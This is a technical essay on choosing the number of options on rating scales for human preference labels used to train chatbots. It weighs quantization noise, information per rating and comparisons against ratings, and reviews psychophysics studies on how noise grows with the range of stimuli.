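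All this assumes that the answer format doesn't change the labeller's impression, which doesn't always hold. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to 100 people each on Mechanical Turk. Some people gave each item a number, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. For the areas of circles, the converted answers were wrong 18% of the time and the direct comparisons 6%. For distances between cities, the figures were 46% and 17%. If people compared items by first scoring each one, the direct comparisons should not have been more accurate. Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge differently in the two formats, so the inequality doesn't apply between them. Lengthening a rating scale is a smaller change, but it could have a similar effect.

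The analyst also has to know or estimate the labeller's thresholds. Treating the numbers 1 to 7 as evenly spaced when the thresholds are not can introduce errors that a shorter scale would have hidden.

### Bits per rating

The information in a rating is the uncertainty about which option the labeller will pick, minus the uncertainty that remains once the quality is known. With two options and evenly spread quality, the labeller uses each option half the time, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. Once the quality is known, the full bit remains if the quality is exactly on the threshold, 0.63 bits remain if it is σ away, and 0.16 bits remain if it is 2σ away. At A/σ = 3 the average remaining uncertainty is 0.43 bits, so the rating transmits 0.57 bits.

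The same calculation for longer scales, with thresholds that divide the range equally, gives these values.

| Options (M) | Bits per rating at A/σ = 3 | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0.97 | 100% |

Going from two options to three adds more information than going from four to any larger number. Even with unlimited options, a label conveys less than one bit, because the labeller's noise sets the limit. Doubling A/σ from 3 to 6 would raise the maximum to 1.76 bits, a far larger gain than any change to the form could give.

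### Rounding as extra noise

We can approximate the effect of rounding on precision by treating it as a second source of noise on top of the labeller's own. If each option covers a range of quality of width w, and the analyst replaces each rating with the midpoint of that range, the rounding error lies between −w/2 and w/2. If all values in that interval are equally likely, the error has variance w²/12. Adding the labeller's own noise variance, σ², gives a total of σ² + w²/12.

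With five options at A/σ = 3, the range of 6σ gives w = 1.2σ, and w²/12 is 0.12σ². The team needs 12% more ratings than it would with an unlimited scale to reach the same precision. Since w = 2A/M, the general formula for the extra variance, as a share of σ², is

x = (A/σ)² / (3M²)

At A/σ = 3, the loss is 33% for three options, 12% for five, 6% for seven and 2% for eleven. Doubling the number of options divides the loss by four. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, found the same pattern in a more general analysis, where the loss falls exponentially with the number of bits used to record each measurement. They also found that unevenly spaced intervals are only slightly better than even ones.

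Solving for M gives the number of options that keeps the loss below a chosen x:

M = (A/σ) / √(3x)

For a loss of 10%, that is about 1.8 times the range-to-noise ratio. The last column of the next table rounds this number up, and the other columns give the information transmitted.

| A/σ | Bits, 2 options | Bits, 5 options | Bits, unlimited | Options for under 10% extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
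| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 11 |

Two options capture 65% of the available information when the ratio is 1.5 but only 45% when it is 6, so long scales suit consistent labellers and varied material.

*Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (Moschitta, Schoukens and Carbone, 2018) studied a constant voltage that an instrument measures repeatedly, rounding each reading. It found the w²/12 model reasonable once the noise exceeds about a third of the step, so w should be less than 3σ. With wider steps, precision depends heavily on where the value lies. If σ is only an eighth of w and the value is near the middle of a step, nearly every reading comes out the same, so averaging a thousand of them adds almost no information to the first. More noise would help, because it would push some readings across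 the nearest threshold, and the share that cross indicates how close the value is. Engineers sometimes add noise for this reason, a practice called dithering. Labellers at A/σ = 3 are already noisy enough if the scale has at least three options.

Moschitta and colleagues also assumed a scale without ends, whereas a rating form has a top option that covers everything from "very good" upwards. With three options at A/σ = 3, a rating of a response in the middle of the range keeps 74% of the information in the unrounded impression, close to the 75% that the approximation predicts. For a response at the very top of the range, the share is only 13%. Five options raise it to 38% and seven to 52%. Training pushes a language model towards the top of the range, so developers probably care most about distinctions there. They could improve these ratings without lengthening the scale by making the top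 option so demanding that even excellent responses only sometimes earn it.

### What the published simulations assumed

Since the 1920s, psychologists have asked how many options to offer, and many have answered "about seven". James Ramsay's 1973 analysis of the precision of estimated scale values is one of the best-known examples. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, list it among the works that favour seven but object to its small sample. They also cite two earlier simulations that found no substantial gain beyond five.

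Their own simulation had two raters judge 200 cases on scales with 2 to 100 points, with 10,000 runs per condition. Reliability, measured by the ICC, rose steeply up to seven points and hardly at all after that. For example, when the raters agreed exactly on 60% of cases, the ICC was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with a hundred.

The weak point of the analysis is that it uses the same rates of exact agreement for every length of scale. Two noisy labellers at A/σ = 3 would agree exactly 81% of the time with two options, 33% with seven and about 6% with a hundred. Raters who agree exactly on 60% of cases on a 100-point scale would have to be extraordinarily consistent, and their reliability should be close to 1 if their other ratings differed only slightly.

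A reliability of 0.59 suggests that the simulated disagreements were anything but near misses. If the raters agree on a share a of cases and their disagreements fall at random on all other pairs of options, the reliability is

1 − (1 − a) · M/(M − 1)

With a = 0.6 this gives 0.53 for seven options and 0.60 for a hundred, almost exactly the published values. In that case the flattening at seven comes from the factor M/(M − 1), which approaches 1 however good or bad the raters are. This is little help to a labelling team, because its labellers confuse a 6 with a 7 much more often than with a 1.

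When A/σ = 3, reliability in the labeller noise model happens to level off at the same number of options as in the simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues. Adding w²/12 to the noise variance gives a reliability of about 0.69 for three options, 0.73 for five and 0.74 for seven, approaching a limit of 0.75 as more options are added. But the point where reliability levels off in the model depends on A/σ, which it can't do in the simulation.

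In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano and colleagues (2008) simulated something closer to a questionnaire. Simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answered 30 items with two to nine options, and the correlation between items ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Reliability and validity both improved with more options, but there was little gain beyond seven, so they put the optimum at four to seven.

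If we treat the correlation between two items as the reliability of a single answer, correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 correspond to A/σ of about 0.9 and 5.2. The 10% rule would then call for two options at a correlation of 0.2 and ten at 0.9. Four to seven options is a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know A/σ. Cicchetti and colleagues likewise limit their own advice to investigators with no better basis for choosing, which excludes a team that has run a pilot.

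### Where grading a comparison pays

A plain comparison records only the sign of the difference a labeller perceives between two responses. This perceived difference has noise of √2·σ if the errors in judging the two responses are independent. How much information is lost by recording only the sign depends on the pair.

Fisher information measures the loss. It describes how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels change when the true value changes slightly. If they hardly change, the labels can't reveal the value. Its reciprocal, divided by the number of labels, is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have, and the standard method of estimation (maximum likelihood) approaches this limit when there are many labels. For an unrounded impression, the information is one over the noise variance. The formula that Stoica and colleagues derive for binary measurements gives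 the share of it that a yes-or-no label keeps:

exp(−s²) / (2π · Q(s) · Q(−s))

where s is the true difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. For equal responses, s is 0 and the share is 2/π, or 64%. At s = 2 it is 13%. The labeller then picks the better response 98% of the time, and after a hundred such answers the team knows the direction but can't tell whether the difference is 2 or 2.5.

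The general formula for multi-level signalling error also covers graded labels. In the next table, the four-option scale ("much worse", "slightly worse", "slightly better", "much better") has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 noise standard deviations. The six-option scale adds thresholds at −2 and 2.

| True difference (s) | Two options | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 88% | 92% |
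| 1 | 44% | 78% | 90% |
| 2 | 13% | 46% | 78% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 46% |

Grades help when the responses are equal, but they help most for lopsided pairs. Ogilvie and Olson (1972), in *The method of constant stimuli with two or more categories of response*, reached a compatible result for psychophysical experiments in which people compare stimuli and rate their certainty. In their simulation, using more than two categories gave a more precise estimate of a person's sensitivity.

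Lopsided pairs are more common when the range-to-noise ratio, A/σ, is higher. If a team pairs responses at random from evenly spread quality, 28% of pairs differ by more than s = 2 at a ratio of 3, but only 0.3% do at a ratio of 1.5. Averaged over all the random pairs, a plain comparison keeps 34% of the information at a ratio of 3, and four grades keep 61%. At a ratio of 1.5, the shares are 50% and 80%. Very roughly, then, four grades give as much information as collecting 60 to 80% more plain comparisons, as long as the training method uses the grades and the labellers apply stable thresholds.

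Instead of asking for graded labels, a team can choose better pairs to compare. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) shows that an estimator that gets one bit per noisy measurement needs at least π/2 times as many measurements, about 57% more, as one that sees the full values, for the same accuracy. Its method reaches that limit by comparing each new measurement with the current best estimate. A team does something similar when it pairs responses that its current reward model scores about the same.

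*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this to Bradley–Terry reward models. The information from each comparison is proportional to the product of two terms. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response. It is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when the rewards differ by 3. The second grows with the difference between the responses' features, the numbers by which the model represents them, so two nearly identical responses add almost no information however uncertain the labeller is. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward. Of the eight selection rules they tested on three language models and two datasets, those that balanced the two terms performed best and most consistently.

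### A transmitter chooses what to send

Results on signalling seem to favour very few levels. A sender whose amplitude can't exceed A can choose how often to use each amplitude between −A and A. In 1971 Joel Smith proved that the most informative choice uses only a finite number of amplitudes. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues report in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) that the best signal uses only −A and A until A/σ reaches about 1.665. It then adds a third level at 0, and these three levels are enough until A/σ reaches about 2.786.

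At the ratio of 1.5 estimated for chatbot answers, a transmitter should therefore send only the two extremes. That conveys 0.76 bits per signal, nearly twice the 0.40 bits that a labeller with an unlimited scale can convey about evenly spread quality. The labeller conveys less because they have to rate every response, including the mediocre ones that noise makes hard to tell apart. The transmitter's advantage is smaller at A/σ = 3, where the labeller can convey at most 0.97 bits and the transmitter at most 1.29, by a bound that *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (2015) credits to McKellips.

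None of this is a reason to use a two-option form, because Smith's result concerns how many amplitudes to send, while the number of options determines how finely the receiver records what arrives. Even when the sender uses only two amplitudes at a ratio of 1.5, a receiver that keeps its full reading gets 0.76 bits, and one that rounds to the nearer amplitude gets 0.65.

A team could imitate the transmitter by collecting ratings only for excellent and terrible responses. Each rating would then carry more bits, but mostly about distinctions that don't require a labeller.

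### A rule that includes labelling time

More options don't reduce information in this model, so the main reason to stop adding them is the time they take, or a pilot showing that they increase the noise. Hypothesis testing has a similar tradeoff. *Quick powerful tests with grouped data* points out that coarse categories can be better than exact measurements if they make each observation much cheaper.

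For ratings, the number needed to reach a given precision is proportional to the total noise variance, σ² + w²/12. If t(M) is the average time a labeller takes per response with M options, including the time to read it, the total labelling time is proportional to

t(M) · (1 + (A/σ)² / (3M²))

The team should pick the M that makes this smallest. If σ differs between scales in the pilot, the formula becomes t(M) · (σ² + w²/12), with each scale's own σ and w in the same units of quality. The next table shows how much longer each rating can take before a longer scale stops being worthwhile.

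| Change in options | A/σ = 1.5 | A/σ = 3 | A/σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 5% | 19% | over 50% |
| 5 to 7 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 19% |
| 7 to 11 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 13% |

Reading time makes longer scales more attractive. If a labeller spends 60 seconds reading an answer and 4 seconds choosing among three options, a five-option form that takes 2 seconds longer adds only 3% to the total time. The extra time is worth it even at a ratio of 1.5, but seven options would be worth it only if they took less than a second longer than five.

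These break-even points apply to the middle of the range and are too strict for a team that mainly wants to tell the best responses apart. For a response at the very top, with A/σ = 1.5, going from three options to five raises the share of information kept from 46% to 62%, which would justify ratings that take a third longer. Going from five to seven raises it to 68%, which would justify about 10% more time per rating. For chatbot answers, five options are a reasonable default and seven are defensible, while eleven or a hundred would need a pilot showing a much higher A/σ. A team with money left over should usually buy more ratings instead of finer ones. *Adaptive Quantizers for Estimation* (2012) gives similar advice for sensors, having found that four or five bits per measurement come very close to unlimited resolution, after which adding sensors makes more sense than refining them.

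A similar calculation applies to the choice between ratings and comparisons. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that as labels accumulate, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate in both formats, apart from constant factors. A format that is better per hour with a thousand labels should therefore still be better with a million. In the earlier Mechanical Turk experiments, people who gave numbers took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as those who made comparisons, although the comparison group saw the items in pairs and so probably had fewer answers to give. A team can time both formats in the pilot and add grades to the comparisons if doing so lengthens the task by less than about 60%.

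## Checking whether a wider range of quality adds noise

The calculations so far assume that labeller noise is fixed, so doubling the range of quality among responses doubles A/σ. That assumption works for a telephone line, but psychologists have tested its equivalent on people since the early 1950s, mostly with tones, and found that a listener's noise grows with the range once the range is wide enough. It is less clear whether people who read chatbot answers behave the same way, but a team can test this on its own labellers.

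### One tone at a time

In an absolute identification experiment, a listener might learn a set of tones that differ only in loudness and are numbered from softest to loudest. The experimenter then plays the tones one at a time in random order, and the listener gives the number of each. The experimenter counts how often each tone received each answer and calculates the information transmitted from those counts. A listener who makes no mistakes transmits 1 bit with two tones, 2 bits with four and 3 bits with eight.

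Luce, Green and Weber (1976), in *Attention bands in absolute identification*, describe a 1953 experiment in which W. R. Garner used between 4 and 20 tones, always spread over the same 95 decibels. The information listeners conveyed rose to about 2.3 bits, equivalent to identifying five tones without error, and then stopped rising.

George Miller made such results famous in 1956 by collecting them for several senses. The limit was 2.5 bits for pitch, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, 2.2 for the size of squares and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, gives a longer list, from 1.5 bits for the strength of a smell to 4.5 for the angle of a line. Most of its values are between 1.6 and 3.5.

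This plateau by itself is consistent with the error formula. If the range is fixed, information also levels off in the fixed-noise model as options are added, and 2.5 bits would mean that A/σ is about 11. The contradiction appears when experimenters widen the range. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment that spread a set of tones over 420 to 563 hertz in one condition and 363 to 652 hertz in another. The second range is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale that psychologists use for pitch, yet widening it had almost no effect on the errors. Under the formula, doubling A/σ from 6 to 12 with nine levels should cut the error rate from 40% to 12%.

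Listeners confuse two neighbouring tones in a large set but easily tell them apart when they are the only two in the experiment, so poor hearing can't explain the confusion.

### Noise that grows with the range

Nathaniel Durlach and Louis Braida proposed in 1969 that the noise has two sources. One is sensory and has a fixed standard deviation β. The other arises because the listener has to place each tone relative to the rest of the set and remembers the set imprecisely. Its standard deviation is proportional to the range R, the distance from the lowest tone to the highest. Independent variances add, so

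σ² = β² + (cR)²

where c is a constant. The peak amplitude A is R/2, which gives

A/σ = (R/2) / √(β² + c²R²)

When R is small, the sensory noise dominates and A/σ is about R/(2β), so widening the range helps, as it does on the telephone line. When R is large, β has little effect, R cancels, and A/σ approaches 1/(2c). The two kinds of noise are equal at R = β/c, where A/σ is 71% of this limit.

The next table uses c = 0.05, close to the value that a plateau of 2.5 bits implies. The error rates come from the signalling formula.

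| Range R, in units of β | A/σ if noise is fixed | A/σ if noise grows | Seven levels misread, fixed noise | Seven levels misread, growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2.9 | 53% | 54% |
| 12 | 6 | 5.1 | 27% | 34% |
| 24 | 12 | 7.7 | 4% | 17% |
| 48 | 24 | 9.2 | under 0.01% | 11% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 0% | 8% |

A/σ never falls as the range widens, but σ rises from 1.04β in the first row to 2.6β in the fourth. The same two tones therefore become harder to tell apart when the experimenter adds much louder and much softer ones. If labellers work the same way, a team that adds terrible responses to a batch will get a better A/σ but noisier ratings of its good responses.

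Luce and colleagues tested the model on four Harvard students, who identified ten tones over ranges from a few decibels to about 50. They fitted the bits transmitted with the equation R/√(BR² + C), which has the same form as A/σ and levels off at 1/√B. Their estimates of B imply a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.3 bits, depending on the student. The equation fitted well, but they found the theory "wholly ad hoc" because it didn't explain why the noise should depend on the range, or why it should depend on the square of the range.

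*Intensity perception. XIII. Perceptual anchor model of context-coding* (Braida, Lim and colleagues, 1984) later added a mechanism, in which the listener judges each sensation by its distance from perceptual anchors. Stewart and colleagues explain that the anchors sit at the two ends of the range and that the listener counts steps from them with a noisy measuring unit. Each step is a fixed fraction of the range, so a wider range makes every error proportionally larger. The model also explains why people identify the softest and loudest tones best, since these require the fewest steps.

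### Rival explanations of the plateau

Luce and colleagues preferred an explanation based on attention. They proposed that a listener closely monitors a band 10 to 15 decibels wide and monitors the rest of the range only sparsely. A tone inside the band produces a sample of nerve activity roughly ten times as large as a tone outside it, which would cut the noise to about a third. As the range widens beyond the band, more tones fall outside it, so average noise rises until nearly all of them do. After that, the noise is constant again and the information slowly resumes growing, with no ceiling.

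The attention model fitted three of the four students slightly better, but it has four adjustable parameters and the Durlach–Braida model has two. The models disagree most clearly at ranges far above 50 decibels, which the experiment didn't cover. Luce and colleagues also report a result that counts against their own explanation. If the band stays near the last tone, listeners should do better when the next tone is similar, but at most one of the four students showed that pattern.

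In Stewart and colleagues' relative judgement model, the listener compares each tone with the previous one and chooses an answer using the difference and the previous tone's correct number. The model doesn't assume that people remember magnitudes at all. The main evidence for it is that errors depend on the sequence. Answers shift towards the previous tone (assimilation) and slightly away from earlier ones (contrast). Listeners also separate neighbouring tones better when each tone is close to the one before it. Stewart and colleagues review 13 earlier models and credit only one with fully explaining both assimilation and contrast, but that one doesn't explain the plateau. Their own model explains all three, though it relies on the experimenter announcing the correct answer after each tone, which rarely happens in preference labelling.

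An experiment in *Endogenous precision of the number sense* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2026) casts doubt on the ceiling itself. Thirty-six people saw clouds of dots for half a second each and estimated how many dots there were. The numbers ranged from 50 to 70 in one condition, 40 to 80 in another and 30 to 90 in a third. When there were 60 dots, the standard deviation of the estimates was 4.2 in the narrowest condition, 6.8 in the middle one and 8.4 in the widest.

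The noise clearly grows with the range, but more slowly than Durlach and Braida's equation predicts. Extrapolated from the two narrower conditions, the equation gives a standard deviation of 9.7 for the widest. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found that the variance grows linearly with the width of the range, not with its square. People who know the range also pull their estimates towards its middle, which alone would make answers less spread out in a narrow condition. The result held in a model that allowed for this.

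If the variance is proportional to R, A/σ grows with the square root of R. Doubling the range then multiplies A/σ by 1.41, compared with 2 on a telephone line, but A/σ still grows without limit. Dividing half the range by the standard deviations above gives ratios of 2.4, 2.9 and 3.6. With fixed noise, the ratios would have been 2.4, 4.8 and 7.1.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain the pattern by supposing that precise perception takes effort, and that people make more effort where it brings more reward. The relation between noise and range was different in a second task, where people compared the averages of two series of numbers. A team therefore can't take c from an experiment on tones or dots and apply it to essays.

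### Practice, memory and the meaning of the limit

The limits that Miller collected are also less fixed than they seemed. For decades, studies found that extensive practice brought only small improvements. Then a 2004 study by Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues found large gains in identifying line lengths, though with only three participants. *Increasing Capacity* (Dodds, Donkin and Brown, 2011) extended this work to more people and other kinds of stimuli. Of the 58 participants, 22 learned to identify more than nine stimuli, the top of Miller's range. After about ten hours of practice, the best result was equivalent to identifying 17.5 of 36 line lengths without error, or 4.1 bits.

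In *Interpretation of Absolute Judgments Using Information Theory*, Nizami objects to calling any of these figures a channel capacity. In Shannon's theory, capacity is a property of the channel, but listeners' scores change with feedback, practice, motivation and the range of the stimuli, and the theory explains none of these effects. Nizami concludes that the experiments measure how well people remember the categories. He recommends abandoning the experiments because psychologists have more direct tests of memory.

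This objection is persuasive against a universal human limit of seven categories, but it is a weak argument against measuring transmitted information in a pilot, because the measure is valid whether the errors start in the ear or in memory. If memory is the limiting factor, a team has more ways to reduce the noise. It can train labellers for longer, tell them how their ratings compare with an expert's, or keep examples of each rating on the screen.

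### From tones to text

The tones in these experiments differ in one attribute, but chatbot answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else. People transmit more information when stimuli vary in several ways. Miller reports 3.25 bits for a point on a line and 4.6 bits for a point in a square. When listeners rated six attributes of a sound separately, they conveyed a total of 7.2 bits, or about 150 categories. According to *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli*, people can identify thousands of letters and words even though they can perfectly identify only a handful of line lengths.

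The extra capacity may not help with an overall rating, because the labeller has to combine all these attributes into one number. Separate ratings for accuracy and style might convey more in total, although Miller's examples suggest each would be less precise than if the labeller rated only that attribute.

Labellers also have rubrics, which describe what a 4 should look like, so in principle they don't need to judge each response against the rest of the batch. The evidence that this works in practice is mixed. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes research by Shankar and colleagues in which people refined their criteria as they graded, and some criteria depended on the outputs they saw. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that human rubric scores covered the full possible range, but cautions that such a spread doesn't show that a rubric separates levels of quality.

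Reference answers might serve as anchors in Braida's sense, shortening the distance the labeller has to estimate. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that raters who saw an anchor had a significantly higher ICC in one of two setups. They may have perceived quality more accurately, or the anchor may just have drawn their ratings towards the same number.

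*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) is one of several studies that have looked for the sequence effects Stewart and colleagues emphasise. It analysed ratings of machine translations on a 100-point slider. Among reliable workers, each extra point on one translation went with an extra 0.03 points on the next, after allowing for the second translation's quality. The effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last. A coefficient of 0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in scores, so assimilation of this size adds almost nothing to σ. For workers who failed the quality checks, the coefficient was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variance.

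Mathur and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a task with two options, where workers judged which of two events happened first. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, giving one answer lowered the odds of giving it again on the next judgement by about 43%. A team that uses thumbs up and thumbs down should check for this.

Order also affected ratings in other studies, but not always in the same direction. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgements change with the order of the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported a contrast effect, giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found assimilation. Judges scored identical translated sentences an average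 of 1.9 points lower out of 100 if a deliberately damaged sentence had come earlier in the same document. Part of this small shift may be justified, since a sentence can be worse in a document that no longer makes sense.

### Zooming in on the best systems

The experiment that comes closest to testing range on AI outputs used synthetic speech. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with 187 speech systems that listeners had rated together on a five-point scale. They then had new listeners rate only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems.

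Listeners adjusted their use of the scale to the samples they heard. In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, many samples did, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points. The adjustment was only partial, since high scores were still the most common.

The narrower tests also separated the best systems more clearly. Among the 55 pairs of top-11 systems, the original test found 2 statistically significant differences and the 11-system test found 25. The number of ratings doesn't explain this, because the 93-system test found 11 differences among the same pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. Part of the increase may come from the correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence when a test includes more systems.

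Added noise from a wide range would produce these results, but so would rounding. When M options divide a range R, the rounding variance w²/12 is (R/M)²/12. This is proportional to the square of the range, as in the Durlach–Braida equation, with c = 1/(M√12). With five options, c is 0.058, so rounding alone would keep A/σ from rising above about 8.7, even if the labeller's own noise never changed. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners had five options, so their results can't separate the two causes.

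The narrowing can also happen by accident. Developers collect labels in rounds, and each round usually contains better responses than the last. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes significant differences between older annotations of generated text and new human judgements collected for better models. A rating of 4 may mean different things in early and later rounds.

### Testing the same responses in two sets

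No published experiment appears to have measured labeller noise for the same chatbot answers in sets with narrower and wider ranges of quality. The A/σ of 1.5 estimated earlier for chatbot answers is far below the ceiling of about 11 for pitch. If labellers had the same c as the pitch listeners, nearly all of their noise would not depend on the range, and doubling the range would raise A/σ from 1.5 to 2.9. If half of their noise variance came from the range, doubling it would raise A/σ to only 1.9, and no range could raise it above 2.1.

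To test this, a team can choose about 50 responses of middling quality and include them in two sets. The narrow set adds 50 responses that are slightly better or worse, and the wide set adds 50 that make its range of quality about twice as wide as the narrow set's. The team assigns each labeller to one set at random, gives each a separate random order, and has them rate the shared responses twice. Labellers should use a fine slider, so that rounding isn't mistaken for an effect of range. The shared responses should also be away from the ends of both sets, because people judge the extremes more accurately.

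Labellers who see the narrow set will probably stretch the scale, which enlarges their errors in points along with the real differences. Comparing the raw scatter of the scores would therefore be misleading. The team should instead divide the noise in each set by the spread of the shared responses' true scores, estimating both as in the first pilot. The real differences between these responses are the same in both sets, so the division cancels any stretching of the scale. Let q be the result for the wide set divided by the result for the narrow one, so that q is 1 if the noise is fixed.

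If the wide set has k times the range, the Durlach–Braida equation gives the share f of the noise variance in the narrow set that comes from the range:

f = (q² − 1) / (k² − 1)

The range-to-noise ratio then cannot exceed the narrow set's A/σ divided by √f. The table below assumes that A/σ is 1.5 in the narrow set and that the wide set has twice the range.

| Noise in the wide set relative to the narrow (q) | A/σ in the wide set | Ceiling on A/σ |
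|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a dozen labellers per set, the standard error of q would be roughly 10%, which is enough to detect an increase of 50% but barely enough for one of 20%. The test takes 3,600 ratings, or 60 hours at a minute each. It would be too small to show whether the variance grows with the range or with its square. If q were 1.2 for a doubled range, it would be 1.37 for a tripled range under the first rule and 1.47 under the second.

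If q is close to 1, the team can mix good and bad responses freely and use the fixed-noise formula. If q is 1.5 or more, the team should rate responses of similar quality together, as Cooper and Yamagishi advise for separating systems that are close in quality. Scores from different batches are then no longer directly comparable, so each batch needs some responses in common with the others. Knowles and Lo suggest a related safeguard, which is to start every judge on the same calibration set, covering the range of quality they will see. Alternatively, the team can collect comparisons instead of ratings, because a labeller who sees two responses side by side doesn't have to remember the rest of the batch.

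## Checking what people do with more options

The argument that a longer scale can't lose information assumes that labellers form the same impressions whatever scale they use, but they might not. A labeller who has to choose between a 63 and a 64 could guess or lose track of what the numbers mean, and the extra variation would raise σ. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews the studies on people and calls the findings inconclusive. In some studies extra points improved reliability, while in others very fine scales reduced it.

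Some warnings against long scales have little evidence to support them. A 2016 survey handbook says respondents may have trouble telling too many points apart. MeasuringU's *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?* checked the three studies the handbook cites and found that the first is the simulation by Lozano and colleagues, in which reliability rose with every added option. A simulation also can't test whether respondents get confused, so the evidence has to come from experiments on people.

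### Experiments with 2 to 101 options

In a 1954 study, 236 people rated 20 foods on scales with two to nine categories. The information transmitted grew with the logarithm of the number of categories, so each doubling added about the same amount. The fixed-noise model predicts this only when items are so far apart that noise hardly matters. In the model at A/σ = 3, going from two categories to four adds 0.27 bits, but going from four to seven adds only 0.08.

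Chance can also produce such growth. Researchers often calculate information from a table of how often each item received each rating, and random variation makes these tables look informative even when the ratings are meaningless. With n items, M options and T ratings, the average bias is roughly (n − 1)(M − 1)/(2T · ln 2) bits, which increases with M. For 20 foods and nine categories, the bias is 0.02 bits if all 236 people used that scale but 0.12 bits if only a fifth of them did.

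*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) describes two later recommendations that seem to conflict. Garner (1960) suggested that getting the maximum information takes more than 20 categories. Green and Rao (1970), who simulated how well an analysis recovers the correct solution from ratings, found little extra information beyond six or seven. Both can be right, because Garner's number marks where the gains end and Green and Rao's marks where they become small. At A/σ = 6, rounding to seven options adds 24% to the noise variance and rounding to twenty adds 3%.

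Preston and Colman's experiment covers the widest set of scales. They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person did this on 11 scales in random order, ten with 2 to 11 options and one with 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

The next table gives some of the results. The third column is the correlation between first and second ratings that the fixed-noise model predicts if quality is evenly spread and A/σ is 6.9. That value of A/σ corresponds to the highest measured reliability, 0.94.

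| Options | Retest correlation, measured | Retest correlation, fixed noise | "Quick to use" (0–100) | "Express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 82 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 71 | 79 |

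The measured and predicted values both level off at about seven options, although the model includes no limit on how many categories a person can handle. The agreement may be partly luck, because the measured correlations are probably for totals over five questions, while the model describes single ratings.

The 101-point scale is the exception, with a statistically significant drop in reliability from the eight-point and nine-point scales. If the drop comes from the labeller, the noise variance is about 74% higher than at a reliability of 0.94. But respondents circled a printed number on the shorter scales and wrote one down on the 101-point scale, so the change of format could explain the drop. This is suggestive evidence that very long scales add noise, but it is little help in comparing seven options with eleven.

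Short scales also have an advantage in retest correlations. Someone who gives two restaurants a thumbs up both times is perfectly consistent, even if they like one much more than the other. Preston and Colman therefore also correlated each five-question total with an overall rating of the same business. This correlation rose from 0.83 with two options to 0.87 with seven and 0.89 with 101, but none of the differences was significant.

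A later meta-analysis pooled 2,524 reliability coefficients from 381 samples in psychology, marketing, management and education, and analysed another 289 from personality questionnaires. Reliability rose with the number of options, and it rose more when every option had a verbal label. The coefficients come from different questionnaires, so the increase could be partly due to better questionnaires using longer scales.

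### Why the recommendations differ

Many of the studies measured people, while a labelling team measures responses. Cox's *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* organised 80 years of research by this distinction, calling the two kinds of scale subject-centred and stimulus-centred. A questionnaire about a person usually adds up many answers, which hides most of the information lost by using a coarse scale for each answer.

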